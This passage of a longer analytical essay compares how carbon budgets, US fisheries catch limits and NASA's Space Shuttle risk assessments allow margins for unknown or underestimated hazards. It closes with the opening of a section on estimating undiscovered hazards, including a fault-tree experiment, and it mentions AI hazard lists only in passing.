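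In *Permafrost and wildfire carbon emissions indicate need for additional action* (*Communications Earth & Environment*, 2026), Schädel, Gasser and colleagues estimated the missing processes. They used OSCAR, a simplified climate model that already imitated gradual thaw as simulated by four more detailed land models. They added abrupt thaw first and then fire to see how much each reduced the budget.

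| Process | Cut to 1.5 °C budget (billion tonnes) | Cut to 2 °C budget (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual thaw | 37 ± 30 | 83 ± 58 |
| Abrupt thaw | 35 ± 19 | 72 ± 24 |
| Soil burning and thaw after fires | 51 ± 23 | 103 ± 32 |
| All together | 124 ± 62 | 258 ± 96 |
| Share of a budget that ignores permafrost | 25% ± 12% | 17% ± 7% |

The 25% and 17% include gradual thaw, which the IPCC had already counted. Abrupt thaw and fire alone remove 87 billion tonnes (17%) from the IPCC's 2021 budget for 1.5 °C and 175 billion tonnes (13%) from its budget for 2 °C.

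So the items missing from the list were about eight times as large as the 11 billion tonnes deducted for everything on it. The deduction was so small partly because it was a net figure. Schädel and colleagues give the IPCC's mean estimate for permafrost as 22 billion tonnes of carbon per degree, equivalent to 81 billion tonnes of CO2. The IPCC's total for all the feedbacks was only 26 billion, so the other feedbacks must have offset about two thirds of the permafrost effect.

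Adding the missing 87 billion tonnes to the IPCC's 11 billion gives 98 billion, almost exactly the lump sum that the IPCC had abandoned. The close match is partly luck, since the 87 billion has an uncertainty of ±38 billion and comes from a different model with a later starting date. But if the new estimate is even roughly right, the crude lump sum was more accurate than the IPCC's more careful estimate of 11 billion.

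Schädel and colleagues call their results first-order estimates, and there are reasons to be cautious about their figure of 87 billion tonnes. They assumed that abrupt thaw would speed up in step with gradual thaw, and that the area burned would rise linearly with temperature, a relationship they took from only 12 publications. Their model may also count some carbon twice, because they could not fully separate the carbon released by gradual thaw from that released by the other processes. Several of them work at Woodwell, which had already argued that the IPCC's figure was too low.

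The models also differ on gradual thaw, the best-studied process. It takes 5% to 6% of the 2 °C budget in OSCAR, compared with 20% in the Max Planck team's estimate for this century. The choice of land model may explain part of the difference, because Schädel and colleagues got their largest cuts when OSCAR emulated JSBACH, the land component of the Max Planck model.

Scientists knew about abrupt thaw and fire before 2021, but the IPCC's budget did not include even a pessimistic figure for them. They were known omissions, like a missing earthquake study at a nuclear plant. Individual collapses are often only tens or hundreds of metres across, too small for global models to represent easily, and data on ground ice are scarce. *What changes for climate targets when permafrost emissions are included?*, the researchers' summary of the study, explains that a full simulation is still not feasible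 in time to inform policy. A list built from what models can represent will omit such processes however large they are. Adding both to the list would still leave no reserve for a feedback that nobody has thought of.

### Revisions to the known terms

The budget for 1.5 °C fell from 500 billion tonnes at the start of 2020 to 130 billion at the start of 2026. Emissions account for about 250 billion of the fall. The other 120 billion, or 24% of the original budget, came from revised estimates of terms already in the equation.

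The largest revision, of about 100 billion tonnes, concerned aerosols, which are tiny particles of pollution that cool the planet. Updated models gave them a stronger cooling effect, so the world will warm more as countries clean up their air. By January 2023, after this revision and three more years of emissions, the central estimate had already fallen to about 250 billion tonnes. Smaller reductions came from a new set of emissions scenarios and from unexpectedly high recent temperatures.

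Revisions have also increased the budget. Rogelj calculates that, after adjusting for emissions, the IPCC's 2021 budget was about 300 billion tonnes larger than its first one, from 2013, mainly because scientists stopped carrying errors in modelled past warming into the future. In Forster and colleagues' series, the estimate stayed at 130 billion tonnes between the last two updates, although people had emitted about 42 billion tonnes. According to Climate Change Tracker, estimated human-caused warming had risen less than expected.

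The newest annual estimate, published on 10 November in the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, is slightly higher. It puts the remaining budget at 150 billion tonnes, less than four years of emissions at the current rate. Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026) lists the previous edition's figure as 170 billion. The budget therefore fell by 20 billion in a year when projected emissions were 43 billion.

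A 17% reserve for missing feedbacks would not have covered a 24% error in the known terms, let alone both, so the two need separate margins. The budget also includes an assumption about how far countries will cut methane and other non-CO2 emissions. Forster and colleagues estimate that it could be around 200 billion tonnes higher or lower depending on those cuts. If the cuts fall far enough short, no CO2 budget for 1.5 °C remains, even before a reserve is deducted.

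### The case against a lump deduction

A lump sum is hard to defend to anyone who has to give something up for it. The 100 billion tonnes equalled about two and a half years of global emissions, and a government couldn't tell from the label how much of it was for permafrost, or what evidence would justify cutting it to 50 billion. A lump sum is also harder to correct than an itemised estimate, which scientists can improve one line at a time and critics can check for omissions. Because the IPCC had explained what its figure included, Woodwell could object that it left out abrupt thaw, and Schädel and colleagues could then estimate the size of the gap.

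These are strong arguments for itemising, but they don't justify setting the remainder to zero. The IPCC could have deducted 11 billion tonnes for the feedbacks it had assessed and suggested a further amount for those it had not. Instead, as Schädel and colleagues note, it had only "medium confidence" in the budgets because abrupt thaw and fire were poorly represented. That rating is an honest warning, but it doesn't give an amount to deduct from the 500 billion tonnes.

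The IPCC's defenders could reply that its job is to report the evidence, and that governments should decide how cautious to be. Rogelj similarly argues that anyone who uses a carbon budget has to choose a temperature limit and an acceptable chance of exceeding it, and that neither choice can be settled by science. The size of a reserve for missing feedbacks is a choice of the same kind. In 2018 governments could see a separate 100 billion tonnes and decide whether to subtract it. But the headline figure they received in 2021 already included the feedbacks, so they could reasonably have assumed that no further allowance was needed.

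If governments had divided up the 2021 budget but kept 100 billion tonnes in reserve, they could have taken the 87 billion tonnes later estimated for abrupt thaw and fire from the reserve and left every country's allocation unchanged. Without a reserve, the 87 billion has to come out of the allocations, and countries will argue about whose. Schädel and colleagues suggest that responsibility should follow past emissions and not fall mainly on the countries that have permafrost. Even with a reserve, only 13 billion tonnes would be left for the next omission, so governments would have to decide whether to refill it. Anyone who subtracted a new AI hazard from the reserve in a risk budget would face the same decision.

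## Buffers between overfishing limits and catch limits in US fisheries

The IPCC left governments to decide how cautious a carbon budget should be. US fisheries law divides a similar decision between scientists and managers. Scientists estimate how far wrong a limit on fishing might be, and managers choose what chance of exceeding the true limit they will accept. On the West Coast, a formula uses both to calculate a buffer. This buffer grows as uncertainty increases, unlike the customary 10% margin in water pollution limits.

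### Three limits for each stock

A stock is a population of fish that managers treat as a unit. Congress amended the main fisheries law, the Magnuson-Stevens Act, in 2006 to require annual catch limits. Eight regional councils recommend the limits, and the National Marine Fisheries Service decides whether to approve them. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Harvest Specifications Impact Analysis for 2027-28 Biennium* (2026) describes three steps for the West Coast:

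1. Scientists estimate how many fish there are and apply the fishing rate that should give the largest sustainable catch. The result is the overfishing limit.
2. The council's scientific committee sets a lower figure, the acceptable biological catch, to allow for scientific uncertainty about the overfishing limit.
3. The council sets the annual catch limit at or below that figure. It may go lower because its controls on fishing may not work perfectly, or for ecological or economic reasons.

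The council then divides the annual catch limit among groups such as tribes, trawlers and anglers.

The third step can create a large reserve. For shortbelly rockfish, the council set a catch limit of 500 tonnes when the acceptable biological catch was 5,789 tonnes. Boats exceeded the limit in 2018 and 2019, but there was minimal risk of overfishing, according to the National Marine Fisheries Service and Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Joint Report on Harvest Specifications Flexibilities and Adaptive Management* (2025). For most species, the council sets the catch limit equal to the acceptable biological catch, so the only buffer is the one from the second step.

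### The formula

Scientists treat the logarithm of the true overfishing limit as following a bell curve around their estimate, with a standard deviation of σ. The council chooses P*, the chance it will accept that the acceptable biological catch is above the true overfishing limit. Then

Acceptable biological catch = overfishing limit × exp(σ × z)

where z is the point on a standard bell curve that has a fraction P* of the area below it. For P* = 0.45, z is −0.126. If σ is 0.5 and the estimated overfishing limit is 10,000 tonnes, the acceptable catch is 10,000 × exp(−0.063), or about 9,390 tonnes, and the buffer is 6%.

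| σ | Where the Pacific council uses it | Buffer at P* = 0.45 | At P* = 0.40 | At P* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | Good data, until 2020 | 4% | 9% | 45% |
| 0.5 | Good data, since 2021 | 6% | 12% | 56% |
| 1 | Moderate data, since 2021 | 12% | 22% | 81% |
| 2 | Poor data, since 2021 | 22% | 40% | 96% |

The Pacific council's plan for groundfish, which live on or near the seabed, caps P* at 0.45. P* is the probability of overfishing if boats take the whole acceptable catch. A value of 0.5 would mean no buffer, so the cap requires little caution. To be 95% sure of avoiding overfishing, the council would have to give up more than half the catch even for a well-studied stock. Fisheries managers can tolerate a high chance of overfishing because one year of it rarely ruins a stock, and they can lower the limit after the next assessment.

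### How scientists measured the spread

The margin of error in a stock assessment is calculated as if the model's assumptions were correct. It can be smaller for a poorly studied stock than for a well-studied one, because analysts set more of the model's parameters to fixed values instead of estimating them.

Ralston, Punt and colleagues (2011), in *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments*, compared successive assessments of the same stock. Different teams had assessed Pacific whiting 15 times in 18 years, and their estimates of the 1985 spawning stock ranged from 1.2 to 5.9 million tonnes. The researchers collected 81 assessments of 17 West Coast stocks. For each stock and year, they averaged the logarithms of the estimates and measured how far each assessment was from that average. The pooled standard deviation was 0.36, or an error of about 37%.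 The errors reported in the assessments themselves averaged 18%.

All 81 assessments covered stocks with good data. The council's scientists agreed that uncertainty must be at least as high for other stocks, so they doubled σ for stocks with moderate data and quadrupled it for those with poor data, without measuring either multiple.

The overfishing limit depends on more than the number of fish. In *Leveraging scientific uncertainty in fisheries management for estimating among-assessment variation*, Privitera-Johnson and Punt (2019) measured the spread in the limit itself. Using 18 assessments of seven stocks, they projected the limit one year ahead from each year between 1994 and 2008, with random variation in the number of young fish, and found a σ of 0.452. By the older method, those seven stocks had a σ of 0.349, lower than the 0.403 for the full set of 17. The council's scientific committee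 therefore scaled the new result up to 0.521, then rounded it to 0.5. The values for moderate and poor data are still two and four times as large.

Since 2021 the Pacific council has also increased σ as an assessment ages. For widow rockfish, which scientists assessed in 2025, the default σ is 0.5375 for 2027 and 0.575 for 2028. At that rate, the buffer for a stock with good data would rise from 6% to 10% in nine years. Staff had not found another council with a formal rule of this kind.

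Scientists produced no new assessment of Pacific sardine for the 2026–27 season, and old estimates soon go out of date because sardines have a short generation time. The committee kept the previous overfishing limit of 4,645 tonnes but used the σ for poor data. According to the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *April 8-12, 2026* (2026), a summary of that month's decisions, this gave an acceptable catch of 3,613 tonnes, a buffer of 22%. The council then set the catch limit at 2,200 tonnes under its plan to rebuild the stock.

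The North Pacific council allows P* to reach 0.49, while several others use 0.40 or less. According to the Gulf Council's *Inventory of ABC Control Rule Tier Systems* (2019), the Mid-Atlantic council defaults to fishing at 75% of the maximum sustainable rate when its scientists cannot produce a probability distribution for the overfishing limit. That cuts the catch by roughly a quarter. US rules on killing marine mammals start from the 20th percentile of the latest abundance estimate, which at a σ of 0.5 would be 34% below the central estimate.

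### Errors that every assessment shares

Differences between assessments cannot reveal an error they all share. Suppose five assessments put a stock's overfishing limit at between 9,000 and 11,000 tonnes, and all five assume natural deaths will continue at the usual rate. The estimates agree closely, so σ looks small. If a marine heatwave then kills a third of the fish, all five estimates are about 50% too high.

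A shared error like this raises the chance of overfishing much more than an underestimated σ does. With a σ of 0.5 and a buffer of 6%, the chance is 45%. If the true σ is 1 but the estimates are right on average, the chance rises only to 47%. If σ is still 0.5 but the estimates are all 50% too high, it rises to 75%.

Ralston and colleagues call their σ a lower bound. It leaves out errors in forecasts and in the sustainable fishing rate, as well as the effects of climate and of other species, which they considered difficult to quantify. They concede that repeated assessments are not independent, because the assessments share much of their data. The newer σ includes forecast errors, but Privitera-Johnson and Punt assume that growth, natural deaths and the stock's capacity to replace itself will stay constant. They cite evidence that these have changed for several stocks.

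Scientists later abandoned an assumption in their assessments of shortspine thornyhead, a deep-water rockfish. The stock's latest assessment in the 2011 comparison reported an error of 9%, tied for the smallest of any stock, yet its assessments disagreed more than those of any other stock, with a σ of 0.92. The main reason was new information, used in the 2005 assessment, that the largest fish were less likely to be caught than medium-sized ones. A comparison of only the 1994 and 2001 assessments would have missed its effect. A 2023 assessment produced a much lower overfishing limit, and by 2025 the catch limit was 68% below its 2020 level.

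### How the limits held up

New England groundfish provide the clearest evidence that buffers can be far too small. In *Uncertainty in Stock Assessments Impacts Harvest Rates*, Wiedenmann and Jensen found that catches since 2004 were on average 29% below target, but the share of the fish removed was 151% above its target. The largest cause was that scientists had overestimated the number of fish.

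If the share removed is the catch divided by the number of fish, the stocks were about 28% as large as the targets assumed (0.71 ÷ 2.51). Managers would have had to cut the catch targets by about 72% to make up for this. That figure is rough, because averages over many stocks do not divide exactly. The period also includes years before the councils had to set annual catch limits, and σ comes from another coast, so this is not a direct test of the Pacific formula. But most stocks had targets that were too high, which suggests a shared error, since independent errors should have made as many targets too low as too high.

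On the West Coast, the overfishing limits for 2025 and 2027 show how much an estimate can change in one round of assessments. The 2027 figures use the council's default rules.

| Stock | Overfishing limit, 2025 (tonnes) | Buffer, 2025 | Overfishing limit, 2027 (tonnes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sablefish | 39,085 | 6% | 14,935 | −62% |
| Widow rockfish | 12,254 | 8% | 4,916 | −60% |
| Northern yellowtail rockfish | 6,866 | 9% | 5,051 | −26% |
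| Southern bocaccio | 1,849 | 9% | 2,542 | +37% |

Some of each change may be real growth or decline, so the table does not prove that the 2025 limits were wrong. Under the default rules, catch limits fell for 17 stocks and rose for 11. But if the new estimate for sablefish is even roughly right about 2025, a 6% buffer was far too small.

Many stocks had more protection than the buffer gave them because boats caught less than the limit. In 2024, boats took less than half the limit for 31 of the 42 West Coast stocks and groups of stocks. One reason is that different species swim together, so a low limit on one can keep boats from fishing for another. This unplanned margin is larger than the official buffer, but it is smallest for the fish boats most want. In eight of the 14 years to 2024, boats took more than 90% of the limit for northern sablefish.

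### One-tonne buffers

Falling catch limits have created pressure to reduce the buffers. In 2025, staff of the Pacific council and the National Marine Fisheries Service examined raising the cap on P* from 0.45 to 0.499. This would increase the acceptable catch by about 6% for a stock with good data, and by 28% for one with poor data if the council applied the new maximum to that stock too. The scientific committee would first have to confirm that σ did not need to change in response.

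In January 2026, the Service temporarily raised that year's limits for shortspine thornyhead, canary rockfish and petrale sole (*Fisheries Off West Coast States; Pacific Coast Groundfish Fishery; Emergency Action*, 2026). It later extended the action to the end of December. PolicyRisk's summary of the extension, *Emergency Rule Lets Fishermen Catch More Because Fish Are Thriving*, gives thornyhead an acceptable catch of 902 tonnes and an overfishing limit of 970. The buffer is therefore 7%, down from 13% in 2025. For canary rockfish, the extension also removed a further reduction that applies when a stock falls below 40% of its unfished size.

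The council nearly eliminated the buffer for widow rockfish. Its default rule would have cut the catch limit from 11,237 tonnes in 2025 to 4,596 in 2027. In June 2026 it instead chose 6,238 tonnes for both 2027 and 2028, one tonne below a revised overfishing limit (OFL) of 6,239. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Groundfish Harvest Specifications and Management Measures for 2027-28 (Including Amendment 38)* lists this rule as "OFL – 1". For yellowtail rockfish, the council chose 5,050 tonnes for 2027, also one tonne below the OFL.

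The Pacific Fishery Management Council's scientific committee defended the widow rockfish figures in its *Scientific and Statistical Committee Report on 2027-28 Harvest Specifications, Management Measures* (2026). It based the higher overfishing limit on the catch associated with keeping the stock at 40% of its unfished size, which it considered consistent with new federal guidance. It justified the one-tonne buffer, which implies a P* of 0.4999, under a national provision that lets councils phase in large changes over up to three years if the catch never exceeds the overfishing limit. The committee restricted the approach to this case and asked for a proper review before the council departs from its default rules again.

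The usual 6% buffer on the revised limit would have left 5,858 tonnes, the same as an option the council had dropped in April. The council wanted to limit the harm to boats, processors and coastal towns, and its choice still cuts the limit by 44% from 2025. But it also plans a full new assessment of widow rockfish in an upcoming cycle. If it is less confident than usual in the current assessment, σ should be larger under the formula, and so should the buffer.

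The committee's projections suggest that the added risk to the stock is small. The highest chance in any year that widow rockfish will be below 40% of its unfished size rises from 47.4% under the default rule to 49.7%, and the highest chance that it will be below 25% rises from 24.2% to 24.9%. If those projections are based on the current assessment, any error in the assessment also affects them.

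## What the Space Shuttle record says about underestimated risk

NASA can check its early estimates of the Space Shuttle's risk against later ones, much as fisheries scientists measure their errors by comparing repeated assessments of the same fish stock. The Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and two of those flights ended in accidents that killed everyone aboard. By the end of the program, engineers knew much more about how the Shuttle could fail, so they could estimate how dangerous the early flights had been.

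### The risk at each launch, in hindsight

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) estimated the Shuttle's risk at important points in its history. It adjusted a late probabilistic risk assessment to match the Shuttle at each point, but kept what 30 years of flights had taught. *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) reports the resulting risk of losing the vehicle and crew as 1 in 12 for the first flight and 1 in 90 for one of the last. An early press account, which *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011) quotes, gave 1 in 9 for the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16.

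The last of those 16 was Challenger's final flight in January 1986. A rubber seal called an O-ring failed in one of its solid rocket boosters, and the Shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch.

Hamlin found that the risk changed in steps. It barely improved over the first 25 flights, fell sharply when engineers learned from accidents what to fix, and sometimes rose. NASA (2014) gives the size of the main steps in the second volume of its *System Safety Handbook*. The last column below is approximate because it applies these steps in turn to a starting risk of 1 in 10.

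| Change | Effect on total risk | Risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign of the boosters after Challenger | −40% | 1 in 17 |
| New protective coating on the boosters' nose caps | −53% | 1 in 35 |
| New process for applying foam to the fuel tank | +80% | 1 in 20 |
| Vent holes in the foam | −55% | 1 in 43 |
| Inspection and repair in orbit after Columbia | −35% | 1 in 67 |

The increase was a side effect of the ban on CFC-11, a Freon that damages the ozone layer. NASA had used CFC-11 to apply the foam, and with the new process more debris hit the Shuttle during launch. In 2003, a piece of foam broke a hole in Columbia's wing, and the crew died during re-entry.

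Most earlier estimates were far more optimistic:

| Date of estimate | Chance of losing the crew | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Engineering judgement |
| 1983 | About 1 in 35 | More use of failure data |
| Before Challenger | 1 in 100,000 | NASA managers |
| Just after Challenger | 1 in 78 | Contractor's study |
| 1995 | 1 in 131 | Risk assessment of some systems |
| 1998 | 1 in 234 | Similar, unpublished |
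| 2003–2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 | Full risk assessments |

The contractor's figure comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, and the managers' figure comes from Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*. Benjamin and colleagues collected the other figures.

Compared with Hamlin's 1 in 12, the 1982 estimate was at least 80 times too low and the 1983 estimate was three times too low. The estimates differed largely because of whether analysts used the data they had. Jones recounts that an early study found a launch failure rate of about 1 in 40 for solid-fuel boosters, but that NASA chose to assume 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000.

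### Removing what the accidents taught

The early estimates can't show how large a reserve a competent analysis needs, because some rested on little evidence and others left out whole systems. The 1995 assessment, for instance, covered only three of the orbiter's systems, plus propulsion. Benjamin and colleagues therefore estimated what a full risk assessment would have found if analysts had carried it out before the accidents:

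1. They took Hamlin's list of accident scenarios for the first flight, with a total risk of 8.3%, or 1 in 12.
2. They picked out the two scenarios that the accidents had revealed to be much more likely than expected: a catastrophic failure of a solid rocket motor, as on Challenger, and debris strikes during launch, as on Columbia.
3. They replaced the probabilities of these two scenarios with present-day values, 1 in 940 and 1 in 1,500.
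4. They added up the list again and got 2.4%, or 1 in 42. This is the counted risk.
5. They did the same for later flights, which gave them a second curve below Hamlin's.

Just before the Space Shuttle's 25th flight, the total risk was about 5 times the known risk. Before the 87th, it was about 3 times. The unknown risk was therefore about 4 times the known risk before the 25th flight and twice the known risk before the 87th, so the reserve would need to be about 80% of the total risk target in the first case and 67% in the second.

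The same figures give a smaller unknown-to-known ratio for the first flight. Dividing 8.3% by 2.4% gives about 3.5, so the ratio is 2.5 and the reserve share is 71%. Benjamin and colleagues use the higher ratio, from the 25th flight, in their advice for systems that have not yet flown. With a total risk target of 1 in 100, using that ratio instead of the first-flight ratio cuts the risk allowed for known hazards from 2.9 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000.

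The third step is the most debatable, because today's low probabilities are for a Shuttle that engineers had already repaired. Nobody knows whether a careful analyst in 1981 would have arrived at the same numbers. Jones reports that before the Challenger accident, NASA's Johnson Space Center put the probability of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000.

The lower curve also includes hazards that analysts learned about later. Orr, who worked on the Shuttle's flight software, helped persuade NASA to add software errors to the risk model. For the first flight, the estimated chance of a fatal software error was 1 in 600, the seventh-largest risk. In September 1981, between the first and second flights, astronauts were practising an emergency landing in Spain when all four main computers in the simulator locked up because of faulty code that had already flown on the first flight. The backup system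 took over.

Benjamin and colleagues' method counts this software risk as known from the start. Counting it as unknown raises the ratio for the first flight only from 2.5 to 2.7. But Orr's account casts doubt on their view that engineers had found most of the unknown hazards before the first launch. When Challenger flew its last mission, the main flight software still contained more than 300 errors that engineers found over the next 25 years, though probably only a small fraction could have killed a crew.

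### Evidence from other rockets

Two accidents are very little evidence, so Benjamin and colleagues also looked at rockets that had failed more often. Across 19 launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1998, 28% of the first five launches failed, compared with 7% of all launches. Engineers also reduced the known risks over time, so this fourfold difference is not the ratio of total to known risk.

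Most of these rockets had never had a probabilistic risk assessment. For three of them, Benjamin and colleagues instead used the launch record to calculate a running failure rate, based on how many launches it took to reach ten failures. Atlas had its first ten failures in 19 launches, an initial rate of 53%. They also estimated how much of the initial rate came from known causes. They treated the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets as one family. Their fitted curve for that family's total risk starts at 72% and falls quickly, while the curve for known risk starts at 7.3% and falls slowly.

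| Programme | Initial total risk ÷ known risk | Unknown-to-known ratio | Reserve share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molniya/Soyuz | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Shuttle, before flight 25 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Atlas | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| Delta | About 1 | About 0 | About 0% |

Benjamin and colleagues attribute the order to the pressure on each programme and the novelty of its design. The Soviet Union developed Molniya and Soyuz in a great hurry early in the Cold War, and the United States built Atlas under somewhat less pressure. Delta's designers started from an existing rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Thor failed on its first five flights, while Delta failed on its first and then succeeded 22 times in a row.

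These ratios depend heavily on how an analyst reads the charts. In its handbook, which the paper's three authors helped write, NASA describes Atlas's ratio as about the same as the Shuttle's, which would raise Atlas's reserve share from 67% to 80%. NASA warns that other statistical methods could give significantly different results and says the example is meant to teach a way of thinking, not to defend particular margins.

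Benjamin and colleagues also found that the total risk halved about every 40 flights, for the Shuttle as well as the three rockets:

Risk after n flights = initial risk × e^(−0.018n)

They attribute the similar rates to a common policy of fixing each unexpected cause of failure as soon as it appeared. On this curve, the Shuttle's risk should have fallen by 36% over its first 25 flights, but Hamlin found hardly any improvement. Frequent rocket failures give engineers many causes to fix, whereas the Shuttle's first 24 flights gave them mainly successes and warning signs that managers could explain away. A reserve that automatically shrank with every flight would have reduced the Shuttle's protection while its two largest hazards remained.

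### Margins from zero to nine times the counted risk

Benjamin and colleagues used this evidence to draw up a table of suggested margins for systems that have not yet started operating. They also used the reactor accident record, studies of human error, and reliability data for aircraft, electrical and army equipment. Some of that equipment failed 6 or 12 times as often when new as later. They divided these figures by two to allow for improvements in technology, an adjustment they took from the Shuttle.

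| Margin ÷ counted risk | Reserve share | Conditions | Main precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with evidence that the risk has levelled off | All four programmes after 125 flights |
| About 1 | 50% | Mild time pressure at most; safety ahead of cost and schedule; inclusive management; no significantly new technology | Delta |
| About 2 | 67% | Moderate time pressure; cost and schedule at least equal to safety; rather hierarchical management; new technology | Atlas |
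| About 2 | 67% | Significant time pressure and new technology, but safety comes first and management is inclusive | Shuttle, if it had had the improvements made after Columbia |
| About 4 | 80% | Significant time pressure; cost or schedule at least equal to safety; rather hierarchical management; new technology | Shuttle |
| Up to 9 | 90% | Extreme time pressure; cost or schedule well ahead of safety; very hierarchical management; technology well beyond the designers' experience | Molniya/Soyuz |

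"New technology" here also covers new combinations of existing technology, designs scaled up or down beyond what engineers understand, and parts so tightly linked that trouble in one spreads quickly to others.

The precedents don't always match the margins in the table. Delta's initial unknown risk was about nil, yet the table gives a margin of 1 for a system like it. That may be sensible caution, since few new systems can draw on so much experience, but Benjamin and colleagues don't explain it. The second row for a margin of 2 is based on a hypothetical Shuttle. The conditions in the Atlas row differ from those for a margin of 4 only in having "moderate" instead of "significant" time pressure, so that one judgement can determine whether known hazards get 33% of the target or 20%.

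A good reason to use a ratio instead of a fixed amount is that a fixed deduction that suited the Shuttle would have been much too small for Atlas. The Shuttle's unknown risk was about 8 in 100 just before its 25th flight, while Atlas started with about 35 in 100, even on the lower estimate of its ratio. Benjamin and colleagues argue that general safety measures reduce both kinds of risk. They cite the inspections in orbit, the clearer control room instruments that reactor designers introduced after Three Mile Island, and NASA's management changes after Columbia.

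The Shuttle also provides a counterexample. The redesign after Challenger reduced the danger from the boosters but did not remove the danger from foam, which destroyed Columbia 17 years later. NASA makes a more modest case for ratios in its handbook, saying that they simplify the estimate and seem to fit the differences between programmes. It does not claim that they are the only method that would work.

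NASA also describes the margin as a best estimate of the unknown risk rather than a cautious upper limit. Its projects normally hold enough money and time in reserve to have a 70% chance of staying within cost and schedule, but it considers the unknown part of accident risk too uncertain to justify a high-confidence figure. Like the IPCC's deduction of 11 billion tonnes, such a margin adds little protection if the error is larger than expected.

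### Two known hazards

The Challenger and Columbia accidents both came from listed hazards. Engineers knew before Challenger that O-rings could fail in the cold, and before Columbia that foam from the tank could damage the orbiter. Benjamin and colleagues blame overconfidence after earlier successes, along with poor testing of assumptions. For example, NASA had not properly checked its model of foam damage across the full range of flight conditions. The Shuttle's ratio of 4 is therefore evidence about underestimated hazards, but it is little help in estimating how much risk came from unlisted ones.

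A margin might not have prevented either accident. If NASA had set a total risk target of 1 in 100 in 1982 and used the suggested margin of 4, the counted risk would have had to be below 1 in 500. The 1982 estimate of 1 in 1,000 or better would have met that limit, while the 1983 estimate of 1 in 35 would have exceeded the target even without a margin, so the choice of estimate mattered more than the size of the reserve.

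Benjamin and colleagues anticipate part of this problem by saying that their margins apply only if the counted risk is consistent with full analyses of similar systems that have long operating records. This condition would have excluded the 1982 estimate, but it also makes the table hard to use for a technology that has no such systems to compare with.

The number of accidents doesn't confirm the ratio either. If the early press figures and the later steps are right, the Shuttle should have had about four fatal accidents in its first 86 flights. It had one, and on those figures the chance of one or none was only about 6%. NASA may have been lucky, or the retrospective estimates may be too high. Benjamin and colleagues' curve for known risk starts at 2.2% and falls slowly, and it alone implies about two accidents in 135 flights. There were two, but both came from hazards that the curve leaves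 out or counts at only a small fraction of their risk. The case for a ratio of 4 therefore depends on the risk model's estimates of how likely those hazards were, rather than on an excess of accidents.

### Whether NASA has adopted the margins

NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which reports to the agency's head and to Congress, supported the idea of a reserve in its report for 2014. The panel was concerned about the Space Launch System and Orion, the rocket and crew capsule that NASA was developing for missions beyond Earth orbit. According to Benjamin and colleagues, it warned that the actual risk, especially on early flights, could be significantly higher than the calculated risk, and called for "a healthy margin" between the calculation and the safety limit. It also pointed out that NASA, in the first volume of its own handbook, told programmes to keep such a reserve.

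In the second volume, NASA explains how to calculate a margin for unknown risks. The agency sets a threshold for the total risk of the first flights and a stricter goal for later ones. It divides the threshold by the ratio of total to known risk to get the limit for known hazards. In one example, the threshold is 8 in 1,000, half of it for unknown risks, which leaves 4 in 1,000 for known hazards. After 125 flights the margin is gone, but the total limit has fallen to 2 in 1,000. The limit for known hazards is therefore cut in half, so the decline in unknown risk makes the crew safer instead of allowing designers to accept more known risk.

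However, the threshold in that example does not make the first flights safer. NASA estimates that a new vehicle with an escape system can achieve a known risk of 4 in 1,000, then doubles that figure to 8 in 1,000 to allow for unknown risks. Halving the threshold to set the designers' limit returns the original 4 in 1,000. If NASA had used a factor of 5, the threshold would have been 20 in 1,000 and the designers' limit would still have been 4 in 1,000. A reserve pushes designers to reduce known risk only when the agency chooses the total target independently of what they can achieve.

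The handbook is guidance, and NASA's safety office lists it in *System Safety* alongside the agency's requirements for vehicles that carry people. But according to the handbook itself, NASA's safety thresholds do not explicitly address unknown risks. Research continued after 2014 with Everett and Dezfuli's (2016) *A Bayesian Approach to Reliability Growth Modeling*, which studied the reliability of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket in connection with NASA's commercial crew programme. It is unclear whether NASA has since made a numerical margin compulsory for commercial crew or Artemis.

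The writer Adam Higginbotham told WHYY, a public radio station, that NASA's commercial crew contracts with SpaceX and Boeing allow a risk of catastrophic failure of no more than 1 in 270. How strict that limit is depends on whether it includes unknown hazards. If it does, the companies would have to show a known risk below 1 in 810 to leave room for unknown risk twice as large, or below 1 in 1,350 to leave room for unknown risk four times as large. If the limit covers only the listed hazards, unknown risk twice as large would put the actual risk at up to 1 in 90, the same as Hamlin's estimate for the Shuttle near the end of its career.

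## Estimating undiscovered hazards from the record of discovery

The Space Shuttle's ratio of unknown to known risk came from two accidents and 30 years of flights. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes, but researchers keep lists of AI hazards and incidents. Such a list is probably still missing a lot if most new entries are of a kind not seen before, but it may be almost complete if nearly all of them repeat earlier entries. Statisticians have turned this idea into formulas, mostly to count animal species.

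### What people miss in a fault tree

A simpler approach would be to ask experts how much their list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested this in 1978, in the original version of the experiment that Russo and Kolzow later studied. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the experiment. Students saw a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start, with six named branches, such as the battery and the ignition, and a seventh for all other problems. They estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Other groups saw the tree with three of the named branches removed.

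Students who saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "other" and another 39% under the starting system, the ignition and mischief. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have put 46.8% under "other", but they put 14% there.

| Group | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | Correct figure for "other" | Actual figure | Share of missing probability moved to "other" |
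|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
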